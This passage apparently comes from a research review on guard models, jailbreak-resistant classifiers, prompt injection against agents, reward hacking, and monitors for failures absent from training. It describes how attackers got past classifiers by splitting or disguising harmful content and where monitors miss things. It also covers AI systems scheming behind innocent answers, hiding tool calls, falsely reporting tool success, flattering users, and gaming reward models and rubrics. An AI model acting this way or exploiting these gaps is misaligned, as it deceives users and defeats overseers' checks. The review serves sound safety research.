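Young's study is good evidence that guard models can miss most new prompts, but only weak evidence of why. An operator who saw a score of 91% on public prompts and assumed similar protection against quietly worded requests would be badly wrong.

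Some of the errors were outputs that contained no verdict. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly flagged only about half of the harmful prompts, but it explicitly let through only 12.5%. For the rest, Young's software presumably couldn't read the output as "safe" or "unsafe". In 11.1% of its responses, the model answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of judging it. Young counted such outputs as errors, but in a live system their effect depends on how the software is set to handle them. If it blocks a prompt only when it reads the word "unsafe", prompts with unreadable verdicts get through.

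### Training on a list of harms

Developers can also start from a description of what they want to prevent. Sharma and colleagues wrote a list of rules, which they call a constitution, covering harmful and harmless content. For chemical weapons, the constitution lists acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

A language model then writes example prompts and responses for each category. Software translates and rephrases these examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers train two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's prompt. The other scores the response for harm as the model produces it, and stops the response if the score gets too high.

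"Constitutional Classifiers" describes a test in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single attack that would get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions in detail. The prize was up to $15,000, and nobody won it in full. But the prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which probably accounts for some of its resistance.

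An improved version was much more usable. It cut the success rate of the generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points and computation increased by 23.7%. The researchers had kept the techniques used in these jailbreaks out of the training data, which makes the result good evidence that a classifier can recognise a listed harm inside an unlisted attack. However, they used their jailbreak prompts to set the classifiers' thresholds, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

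Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same project, describes a public challenge in which 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get through eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did over the next two days, and one of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across a whole subject. Anthropic didn't change the classifiers during the challenge, yet if it had ended on the fifth day, the results would have shown nobody getting through all eight questions.

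### What the successor fixed

The original classifiers judged prompts and responses separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers could exploit this by splitting or disguising harmful content so that neither the prompt nor the response looked harmful on its own. Their new classifier reads the response together with the prompt. To save computation, a simple probe on the protected model's activations checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier.

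Testers made about 198,000 attempts against the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The previous design had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the previous design flagged 0.073%.

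These counts are weaker evidence of improvement than they look. At the old rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time even if the new system were no better. Cunningham and colleagues have other reasons to expect an improvement, including tests on about 7,000 stored jailbreak conversations. In those tests, the probe and the larger classifier made fairly different mistakes, so combining them let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

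The results again depended on who searched for attacks. Testers in the prize programme found no attack on an intermediate version of the system that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Retraining on a few examples

A developer who expects some attacks to get through can try to respond quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with six attack strategies and five ways of updating a defence. They showed each defence a few successful attacks and had a language model generate up to 1,000 variants per strategy. Then they measured how often further attacks succeeded on three language models, all protected by the same guard model.

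Retraining the guard model worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and that of modified versions the model hadn't seen by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly.

Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. After retraining without them, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded, counting both familiar and modified versions. With 1,000 variants per strategy, about 1.3% did. Filters that look for patterns of characters also stopped most of the original attacks but did noticeably worse on the modified ones.

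This is a strong case for keeping a bank, because one stored attack can protect against a whole family. However, the modified attacks were still related to attacks the guard model had seen, and the experiment didn't measure protection against a seventh strategy that nobody had reported yet.

Rapid response also requires someone to notice the first attack, and Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer can identify harmful responses after the system has sent them. Suppose that 200 people a day use a new attack and it works half the time. If the developer notices and retrains within a day, the system sends about 100 harmful responses, and if it takes ten days, the system sends about 1,000. That many may be tolerable if the responses are insults, but not if a single one could help someone cause a disaster. Peng and colleagues therefore say that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate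 when one failure can do great damage.

### When harms can be listed

The case for Constitutional Classifiers assumes that developers can list harms even though they can't list attacks. This is most plausible for a narrow subject in which the harm is visible in the text. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whatever attack produced them, and experts can name the relevant chemicals and steps. New routes to a chemical weapon also appear much less often than new attacks.

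Putting a harm on the list doesn't ensure that a classifier will detect it in disguise. The attacks on the first classifiers worked because they presented listed harms in forms the classifiers couldn't detect. Attackers also look for weaknesses outside the classifiers. In the prototype test, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. The best-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading rules, for example with very long answers that touched on many of the expected points but gave little practical help.

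For a general assistant, the larger problem is harm that nobody put on the list. A classifier trained to detect chemical weapons requests isn't trained to detect fraud, so passing it is no evidence that a request isn't fraudulent. Anthropic has published a list of the cybersecurity harms that the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model are and aren't designed to prevent, so users can see which harms they can't expect the classifiers to catch.

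Many subjects also have no natural boundary between harmful and harmless. In biology, for example, legitimate researchers need some of the same knowledge as people planning an attack. Anthropic describes rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier with advice from outside experts and retraining it so that it flagged many fewer harmless requests. The new rules describe permitted uses in more detail, but some requests will fit neither the permitted nor the prohibited descriptions. The classifier must still score these requests, and the rules don't determine what the scores should be.

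A list of harmful content also works poorly for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with files, web pages and software tools. Whether an agent's action is harmful often depends on what the user authorised. For example, emailing a customer file may be the assigned task or a leak.

### Recognised and silent passes

Even when a test covers the right harm, an agent can pass it for different reasons. The agent might notice a malicious instruction in a document and refuse to follow it, read the instruction but not act on it, or never open the document.

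Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *AGENTS4D*. They added a harmful instruction to each of a set of ordinary office tasks, such as combining policy files into a staff manual. The instruction could be in a file, a web page or the agent's stored memory, for example. They ran 328 such tasks on 20 combinations of a language model and the software that lets it use tools. Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 (68.0%) were unsafe, 1,971 were safe and 128 had no reliable verdict.

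| Kind of safe run | Runs | Share of safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recognised the risk and acted to prevent harm | 356 | 18% |
| The agent met the instruction and caused no recorded harm, with no sign that it recognised the risk | 1,072 | 54% |
| The records don't confirm that the agent met the instruction | 543 | 28% |

Zhou and colleagues call the middle group "silent handling". Fewer than one in five safe runs contained evidence that the agent had understood the danger. Runs in which the agent may never have met the instruction are weak evidence of how it would respond. Excluding those runs and the ones without a verdict raises the unsafe share to 75.8%.

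Two agents with similar safety scores can differ greatly in how often they show that they recognised the risk. With the agent software OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 showed recognition in only one of its 109 safe runs, while MiniMax-M3 did so in 68 of 137. The difference may partly reflect how much of their reasoning the two models write down. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to look for signs of recognition in the agents' messages and records, so an agent that understood the risk but didn't mention it would count as silent.

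The record of a silent pass doesn't show which feature of the case kept the agent safe, so it is hard to tell whether the agent would handle a different version. Some silent agents may still be reliably safe because they stick closely to the user's task. In these tests, an agent's unsafe rate differed by an average of 41 percentage points between cases that had the same task, strategy and intended harm but hid the instruction in different places. Chance explains some of this difference, because each comparison involved only about two cases and each agent ran each case once.

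In 97% of the unsafe runs, the agent still produced the document or file the user asked for, so users would rarely have noticed a failure from the finished work.

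## Experiments on reward models under optimisation

A guard model only judges text, whereas a reward model also influences what gets written. Developers train language models to score highly on it, or generate many responses and keep the one it scores highest. If the reward model scores some kind of response too highly, both methods tend to produce such responses, which is called reward hacking. Several remedies lower the scores of unfamiliar responses. In experiments, they prevent much of the reward hacking but miss overrated responses that look ordinary.

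### Why an unseen flaw has no learned penalty

The Bradley–Terry loss measures how badly a reward model's scores predict the choices people made. For a pair in which someone preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻, it is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average loss.

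Suppose a very simple reward model looks only at a response's clarity, c, and its number of invented citations, i:

r = a·c + b·i.

The loss for a pair then depends on a(c⁺ − c⁻) + b(i⁺ − i⁻). If no response in the training data contains an invented citation, the second term is always zero, so the loss does not depend on b and training does not push b below zero. If b starts at 0.5 and training leaves it there, every invented citation raises the score by half a point. The same happens if both responses in every pair contain the same number of invented citations.

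Real reward models have millions or billions of weights and overlapping features, so a model that has learned to penalise false dates may also give lower scores to invented citations, but the loss does not guarantee this. The model must score the response either way, and none of its possible scores means "unknown".

Testing the reward model on more pairs of the same kind won't reveal the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that accurate predictions for the original responses don't guarantee good results for the different responses that optimisation produces.

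### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose 0.5% of responses have a certain flaw, and the reward model wrongly scores these responses above all others. Best-of-N selection then returns a flawed response whenever at least one of the N candidates is flawed, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995ᴺ. That is 3.9% for N = 8 and 92% for N = 512.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, 90,000 of which were used to train smaller reward models. They optimised language models against the small reward models and checked the results with the large one. The "gold" scores from the large model rose at first and later fell, even as the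 scores from the small models kept rising.

The gold score followed a simple formula. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised language model's responses have moved from those of the original. For best-of-N selection, the change in the gold score is

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, in which the scores change the language model itself, it is d(α − β ln d). Under the best-of-N formula, quality is highest at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If 25 candidates give the best results, for instance, then selecting from about 23,000 is no better than taking a single response at random. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

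Gao and colleagues discuss two mechanisms that bear on the closed-world assumption. The simpler is noise. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, about half of any gain in the score is noise, but quality still rises. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain why the gold score eventually fell. They attribute the fall mainly to optimisation pushing responses outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, a reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

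In Gao and colleagues' tests, larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) therefore treats the safe amount of optimisation as dependent on the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues also found that a penalty for moving away from the original language model worked like stopping early and didn't improve the quality reached at a given distance from that model, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their method can't detect errors that the large reward model shares with the small ones.

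Developers can fill gaps as they appear by collecting comparisons of the new responses and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the optimisation into k such rounds would add βd ln k to the final gold score, under some simplifying assumptions. Because repeated retraining is expensive, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cheaper method that uses the language model's internal activations to update a small part of the reward model at every step. The method raised win rates on a standard chatbot test by 5.2% to 8.0%.

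The cheaper method, however, uses no new human judgements. It creates training pairs by treating the highest-scoring response as better than the lowest-scoring one. If a response with an unseen flaw scores highest, the update treats that response as the better one.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried pessimism, which lowers each response's score in proportion to the uncertainty about it. They argue that developers can collect representative examples of good responses but can't list every way to exploit a reward model. Their method therefore learns what typical responses look like, much as an anomaly monitor does.

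For each response, they take the list of numbers T(x, y) that the reward model computes at one of its layers. They train a smaller network, the predictor, to output the same list. The training data are responses that the language model wrote to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, and nobody has to label them. The predictor's output P(x, y) should be close to T(x, y) for typical responses and further away for unusual ones, so its squared error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

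u(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

The system then generates N responses and selects the one with the highest value of

r(x, y) − λ u(x, y),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose response A has a score of 3 and an unfamiliarity of 2.5, while response B has a score of 2 and an unfamiliarity of 0.5. Ordinary best-of-N selection picks A. With λ = 0.8, A drops to 1.0 and B to 1.6, so the system picks B.

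In the main experiment, a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote up to 512 responses to each problem. Yu and colleagues measured how often the selected response had the correct answer. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K but also tested it on MATH-500, which contains harder maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test | Reward model alone, best result for any N | Reward model alone, N = 512 | Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | Familiarity alone, N = 512 |
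|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone fell almost 8 points from its peak by N = 512, while with the penalty it fell only 1.5 points from a higher peak of 82.6%. Another test varied the weight on familiarity from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (familiarity alone). Accuracy at N = 512 was similar with weights of 0.6 (80.2%) and 0.8 (81.0%), but lower with 0.2 (72.5%).

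Larger predictors matched the reward model's numbers more closely in training but led to lower accuracy (78.4–80.2%, compared with 81.3–82.2% for smaller ones). Yu and colleagues think that the larger networks could also reproduce the numbers for unusual responses, which hides the difference that the method relies on. The choice of target also affected accuracy, which never rose above 74.9% at N = 512 when the predictor had to copy a network with random weights instead of the reward model.

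They also proved that, in a simplified linear setting, the penalty improves on ordinary best-of-N selection by an amount that grows at least in proportion to √(ln N). Going from 8 candidates to 512 multiplies this minimum advantage by about 1.7. The proof needs strong assumptions about the reward model and the predictor, so the experiments are better evidence that the method works.

### When familiarity alone does best

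On BIG-Bench Hard, the system was most accurate (22.1%) when it selected the most familiar response without using the reward model's score. Also using the score halved this accuracy. The 17.3% in the table is the reward model's best result for any number of candidates, including one. Having only one candidate is equivalent to choosing at random, so random selection was at most about 17% accurate. Familiarity alone therefore did better than chance, although the predictor was trained only on school maths.

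Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model had learned to associate surface features with quality, and that these associations dominated its scores on problems much harder than those in its training data. In one example from GSM8K, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah, so the difference between Raymond and David is 100 pounds. Of 1,000 responses, the reward model scored highest a long, step-by-step one that took half of David's amount instead of Sarah's and concluded that the difference was 50. With the penalty, this response fell to 996th place.

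The response also lacked the marker the instructions required before the final answer, which is probably one reason the predictor rated it as unusual. Selecting familiar responses may therefore have helped partly because they were more often in the right format. Many BIG-Bench Hard questions are multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so guessing would score well above 1.7%, which suggests that many of the selected responses contained no answer the grader could read. Yu and colleagues don't report how much of the improvement came from formatting and how much from better reasoning.

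Either way, the result shows that a reward model can be worse than useless on unfamiliar problems. It doesn't show that familiar responses are good, since even on this test the most familiar response was wrong almost four times out of five. Favouring familiar responses helps when the language model's typical responses are better than the unusual ones that the reward model scores highly, but it would also penalise a correct solution that is unusual.

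The best weight on familiarity also changed from one test to another. Keeping the reward model helped on GSM8K, but dropping it worked better on the two harder tests. A developer entering a new area would have to check some answers to find out which applies. The method still selects a candidate even when all of them are unfamiliar. To get an "unknown" verdict, the developer would have to add a threshold beyond which the system refuses or asks a person. Yu and colleagues expect the method to work for safety tasks as well, but they tested only reasoning.

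### Errors that several reward models share

Developers can also estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. Suppose each model's error has a part shared by all the models and a part of its own. Averaging cancels out the individual parts but leaves the shared part. If three reward models overrate a response by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 points, the average error is 2.0 and the standard deviation is only 0.1. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average score removes a twentieth of the error.

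*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models have no shared bias, the loss of quality shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models, so four times as many models would halve it. If they share a bias, adding models doesn't remove it, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that disagreement between the models doesn't reveal it.

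This limit appears in practice. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles did better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in later training. That fits the citation example. If the comparisons don't determine b, its value comes from earlier training, and different pretraining runs can produce different values. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained against several evaluators, but its accuracy on GSM8K still eventually fell while their combined score rose.

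A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) replaces the single score with a probability distribution and penalises responses whose distribution is too uncertain. The uncertainty rose for corrupted data and unfamiliar subjects, and the penalty kept training stable for longer. This uncertainty is close to an "unknown" output, provided the developer's system uses it.

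### Known hacks as outliers

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, changed what the reward model learns. Their version, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short list of numbers S before scoring it. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y),

where X is the text and Y is the human choice. I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The formula favours keeping information that predicts people's choices and discarding the rest.

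InfoRM's designers then compared responses from before and after reinforcement learning. In the compressed space, hacked responses lay far from the original model's responses, measured by Mahalanobis distance, while normal ones stayed close. The pattern held across four language models and 15 datasets. They therefore subtract a multiple of this distance from the score during training, and they prove that this penalty is a form of pessimism.

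The experiment used GPT-4 to find the hacked responses, giving it a list of known patterns: excessive caution, answers that miss the question, and wordy or repetitive text. In effect, this makes a closed-world assumption about hacks, because a response that exploited the reward model in any other way counted as normal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these known hacks stand out, but weak evidence that a new kind of hack would.

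The compression could hide some new hacks. If the comparisons contain no invented citations, information about invented citations doesn't help predict people's choices, so the training formula favours discarding it. A response full of invented citations could then end up in the middle of the normal group. This would be feature collapse, although Miao and colleagues didn't test for it. They found that outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking in an ordinary reward model, which lacks this compression.

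Other results suggest that the method improves responses overall. In tests with Llama2-7B on helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the responses of a model trained with InfoRM in 58.5% of comparisons and those of a model trained with a standard reward model in 13.9%. Adding the distance penalty made little difference on these prompts (28.2% wins and 24.2% losses) but helped more on harmlessness prompts (39.2% and 16.3%). These comparisons don't use the list of hacks, but they still depend on GPT-4's judgement of the responses.

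### Training against a written list of criteria

Some developers replace the learned score with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share it judges to be met. A rubric makes the closed-world assumption easy to see, because nothing outside the list affects the reward.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, they tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts with criteria written by doctors. The judge used in training and a stronger judge, about 20 times as expensive, both graded the responses. At first both scores rose. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On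 science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

A developer who saw only the training judge's scores would have thought the model was still improving. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in a judge would shift its score curve up or down but couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. Errors that change with the responses could, so they also examined the responses, which had become less varied and more like templates. For example, a model could open every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy a criterion about good organisation.

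Both judges used the same criteria on each test, so the decline comes from the model learning to get credit from the weaker judge for criteria it hasn't met, not from flaws that the criteria leave out. Neither judge would detect a harmful feature that no criterion mentions.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues randomly removed about 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. With half removed, the stronger judge's average score over steps 400–600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical test and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science test. Scores still declined after their peak, though on the science test the decline shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4.

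Randomly removing criteria has less effect when several of them are similar. If a rubric states a requirement in three ways and each criterion has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Removing related criteria as a group raises this to 50%, and it improved results further. However, no method of removal can add criteria missing from the original rubric.

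Stopping the ordinary medical run at step 240 would have kept its score of 31.2%, which was higher than the later average with dropout. But a developer can't tell when to stop without a measure of quality that the training doesn't use.

### Errors close to the training data

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a language model with different strengths of a penalty that keeps it near its starting point, then optimised each against three reward models. The version with the strongest penalty produced responses closest to the reward models' training data, yet it had the most reward hacking. Their measure of total damage rose with the strength of the penalty, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. This result contradicts the assumption, made by methods that penalise unfamiliar responses, that errors in the reward model mostly affect such responses.

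This is weak evidence. Three results in random order would line up this way one time in six, so the reported significance level below 5% can't be right for a simple test of the ordering. The paper also describes the same responses as far from the training data in its explanation but close to it in its results. Its main measure is the proxy score minus the true score, so negative values mean the proxy score was too low, but the paper interprets them as a sign that it was too high.

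Better evidence comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment with prompts that push a model towards a mistaken view. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 64 responses that agreed with the view and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, with similar results across several reward model designs.

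Agreeing with someone is ordinary behaviour, and the researchers found sycophancy without extreme optimisation. They didn't measure how far the sycophantic responses were from the training data, but in Feng and colleagues' experiment with monitors, described earlier, even extreme flattery produced activations much like those of familiar conversations. Penalising unfamiliar responses would therefore probably do little to prevent sycophancy. It has also caused trouble outside the laboratory, most visibly in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

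If people often preferred agreeable answers when they made the comparisons, the flaw was present in the data and people rewarded it, so the problem isn't a gap in the data. More comparisons from the same people would make the reward model more confident in the same preference, and giving lower rewards to unfamiliar answers wouldn't correct it. Developers would need better judgements, for example from people who check the facts before choosing.

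Strong optimisation often produces responses that are unfamiliar to the reward model. The evidence suggests that penalising unfamiliar responses can prevent large losses in these cases, as it did on GSM8K. However, some errors occur in ordinary responses, where the penalty has little effect.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

All these remedies start with a score and then correct it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead proposes that a system interpret its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, and only for the situations the designer had in mind.

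In one example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She expects only dirt, grass and targets, so her reward function has no penalty for lava. A robot that follows the function literally may drive straight through any lava it meets. Alice left out the penalty because she had no reason to consider lava, not because she is indifferent to it.

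Inverse reward design turns this into a calculation. It assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If w is a candidate for what Alice really wants, then

P(stated reward | w) ∝ exp(β × value, according to w, of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training),

where β says how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule converts this into a probability for each candidate. Since the training environment contains no lava, candidates that differ only about lava give its behaviour the same value. The stated reward can't distinguish between them, so they keep their relative initial probabilities. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes, the candidates can also include rewards that weren't among the designer's options.

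The robot also has to use this uncertainty when it plans. Suppose three equally likely candidates give crossing the lava a value of −10, 0 or +10. A route through the lava is worth 5 points plus that value, and a route around it is worth 3. The lava route is worth 5 on average, so a robot that maximises the average takes it. But it could be worth as little as −5, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes around.

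Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a simulated grid with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. Robots using this method entered the lava much less often than robots that followed the stated reward, even when the robots had no direct indicator for lava and saw only a list of 50 numbers for each square.

The method did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. A classifier with a fixed set of labels has to assign one of them to lava, and this one sometimes labelled it "target". Planning came after this step, so some of the evidence that the square was unusual had already been lost.

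The comparisons used to train a reward model can be read in the same way as Alice's function, as evidence about responses like the ones people saw. Many different scores for an unseen kind of response fit that evidence equally well. The familiarity penalty of Yu and colleagues uses the same idea without listing the alternatives. Inverse reward design does list them, which in Lavaland required solving a planning problem repeatedly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as a bottleneck for larger environments.

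Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. The set of candidates also has to include one close to what the designer wants. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, and each candidate gave a weight to each colour, every candidate that penalised lava might also penalise harmless ground.

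## Experiments on monitors facing failures left out of their training

A monitor can raise a conversation's harm score when the conversation is unfamiliar, much as a reward model can lower the score of an unusual response. Feng and colleagues tested this with their MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark, which measures how well monitors detect kinds of failure missing from their training data. Adding the unfamiliarity score improved detection of some failures but did almost nothing for others. The most useful version also flagged nearly every harmless conversation in a language that was new to the monitor.

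### Keeping the failures unseen

Young's study of commercial guard models couldn't settle whether they had seen the public test prompts in training. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a restricted set of harmful and harmless conversations. They then tested the models on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of that set:

- jailbreaks, in which a disguised request gets a harmful answer
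- controlling advice, which subtly pushes users towards choices that will hurt them
- extreme flattery
- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a hidden harmful goal and the answer that follows looks innocent
- failed tools, in which the assistant reports success although a program call failed or the program doesn't exist
- hidden tool calls, as when an assistant asked whether 17 is prime also emails the user's data to someone without mentioning it
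- insecure code, in which the assistant writes a program with a security hole

Feng and colleagues checked that these failures were new by having a language model compare every conversation with a description of each failure. The descriptions matched at least 92.8% of the conversations in the corresponding test sets and at most 7.8% of the guard models' training data. Feng and colleagues attributed most of the training matches to mistakes by the language model. However, the 7.8% was for controlling advice, which the guard models later caught far more often than any other failure, so it may have been less new than the rest. The test conversations were also similar to the training ones in length and reading level, so a monitor couldn't use either to tell them apart.

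### Adding unfamiliarity to suspicion

The combined monitor adds two scores for each conversation x:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x).

The monitor adds the guard model's harm score, S_guard, to an unfamiliarity score, S_OOD, such as perplexity or Mahalanobis distance. The weight λ sets how much unfamiliarity counts. The monitor flags the conversation if the total exceeds a threshold.

The weight λ is necessary partly because Mahalanobis distances and guard scores are on different scales. In these tests, the distances typically ranged from 50 to 100, while the guard models' scores were much smaller. With λ = 0.1, two conversations that the guard model scores as equally harmless, at −2, get totals of 4 and 7 if their distances are 60 and 90. A threshold of 5 flags only the second.

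Feng and colleagues kept the false positive rate on familiar safe conversations at 1% and used the largest weight λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar harms, so the unseen failures didn't influence the choice of λ. The 1% limit applies to the total false positive rate, so a detector can't improve recall just by raising more false alarms on familiar conversations.

### Results for each failure

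The main results come from guard models based on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters. The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
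| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven unseen failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% with both detectors, but these figures include the familiar harms. On the unseen failures, the guard model alone caught fewer than one in three harmful conversations, and using both detectors raised this to about two in five.

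Recall improved the most on jailbreaks, rising by almost 24 percentage points. Recall on insecure code stayed below 2% with every method tested on this model. On both insecure code and failed tools, the guard model alone did worse than random flagging, which would catch 1%.

The benefit also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. At a false positive rate of 2%, the guard model alone reached an average of 44.1% (again including familiar harms), nearly matching its average at 1% with both detectors. At 0.5%, adding both detectors raised the average by less than 2 points, from 33.7% to 35.5%. The detectors are therefore likely to help less than the main results suggest if the operator can accept very few false alarms.

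### Why each detector helps where it does

Perplexity works best when unusual wording runs through the whole conversation, as in extreme flattery. It doesn't help with failed tools, where only a few words are unusual. Adding perplexity reduced recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%. One possible reason is that the two scores are added together, so predictable text can partly offset the guard model's score.

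To understand the Mahalanobis detector, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a guard model based on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Flattery and controlling advice fell along the same line, so measuring distance from normal added little. The tool failures and insecure code lay further from that line, and their recall rose the most in relative terms, though it had started close to zero. With this model, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

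The detector's success also depended on which activations it used. The guard model's own activations at the last token of the conversation worked best, with an average of 44.8% including familiar harms. Five alternatives, including activations from the original language model, gave between 39.3% and 40.6%, hardly better than the guard model alone. Feng and colleagues compared these options on the unseen failures, so a developer who had to choose without seeing those failures might have picked a worse one.

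The guard model's own activations did best, which is a little surprising because Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on familiar classes can't be expected to identify unfamiliar inputs, and that this problem has no simple fix. A guard model can fail in this way through feature collapse, where it loses details that would expose a new harm. The low recall on insecure code fits this argument, but the results on jailbreaks show that a guard model's activations can still contain useful signs of unfamiliarity.

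Insecure code is also hard to detect because the conversation containing it can look ordinary. In one test conversation, a user asks for help with an app that tracks car repairs, and the assistant's code puts text from a web address into a database command without checking it. This is a well-known security hole that an attacker could later exploit, but the code is short, conventional and a direct answer to the request.

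### More guard models and larger ones

An ensemble of five guard models had an average recall of 29.5% on the unseen failures, slightly below the 31.3% of a single model. Feng and colleagues used the highest of the five scores, hoping that at least one model would give a high score to an unfamiliar conversation. But the five gave very similar scores to the same conversations, much like the reward models that shared the same errors.

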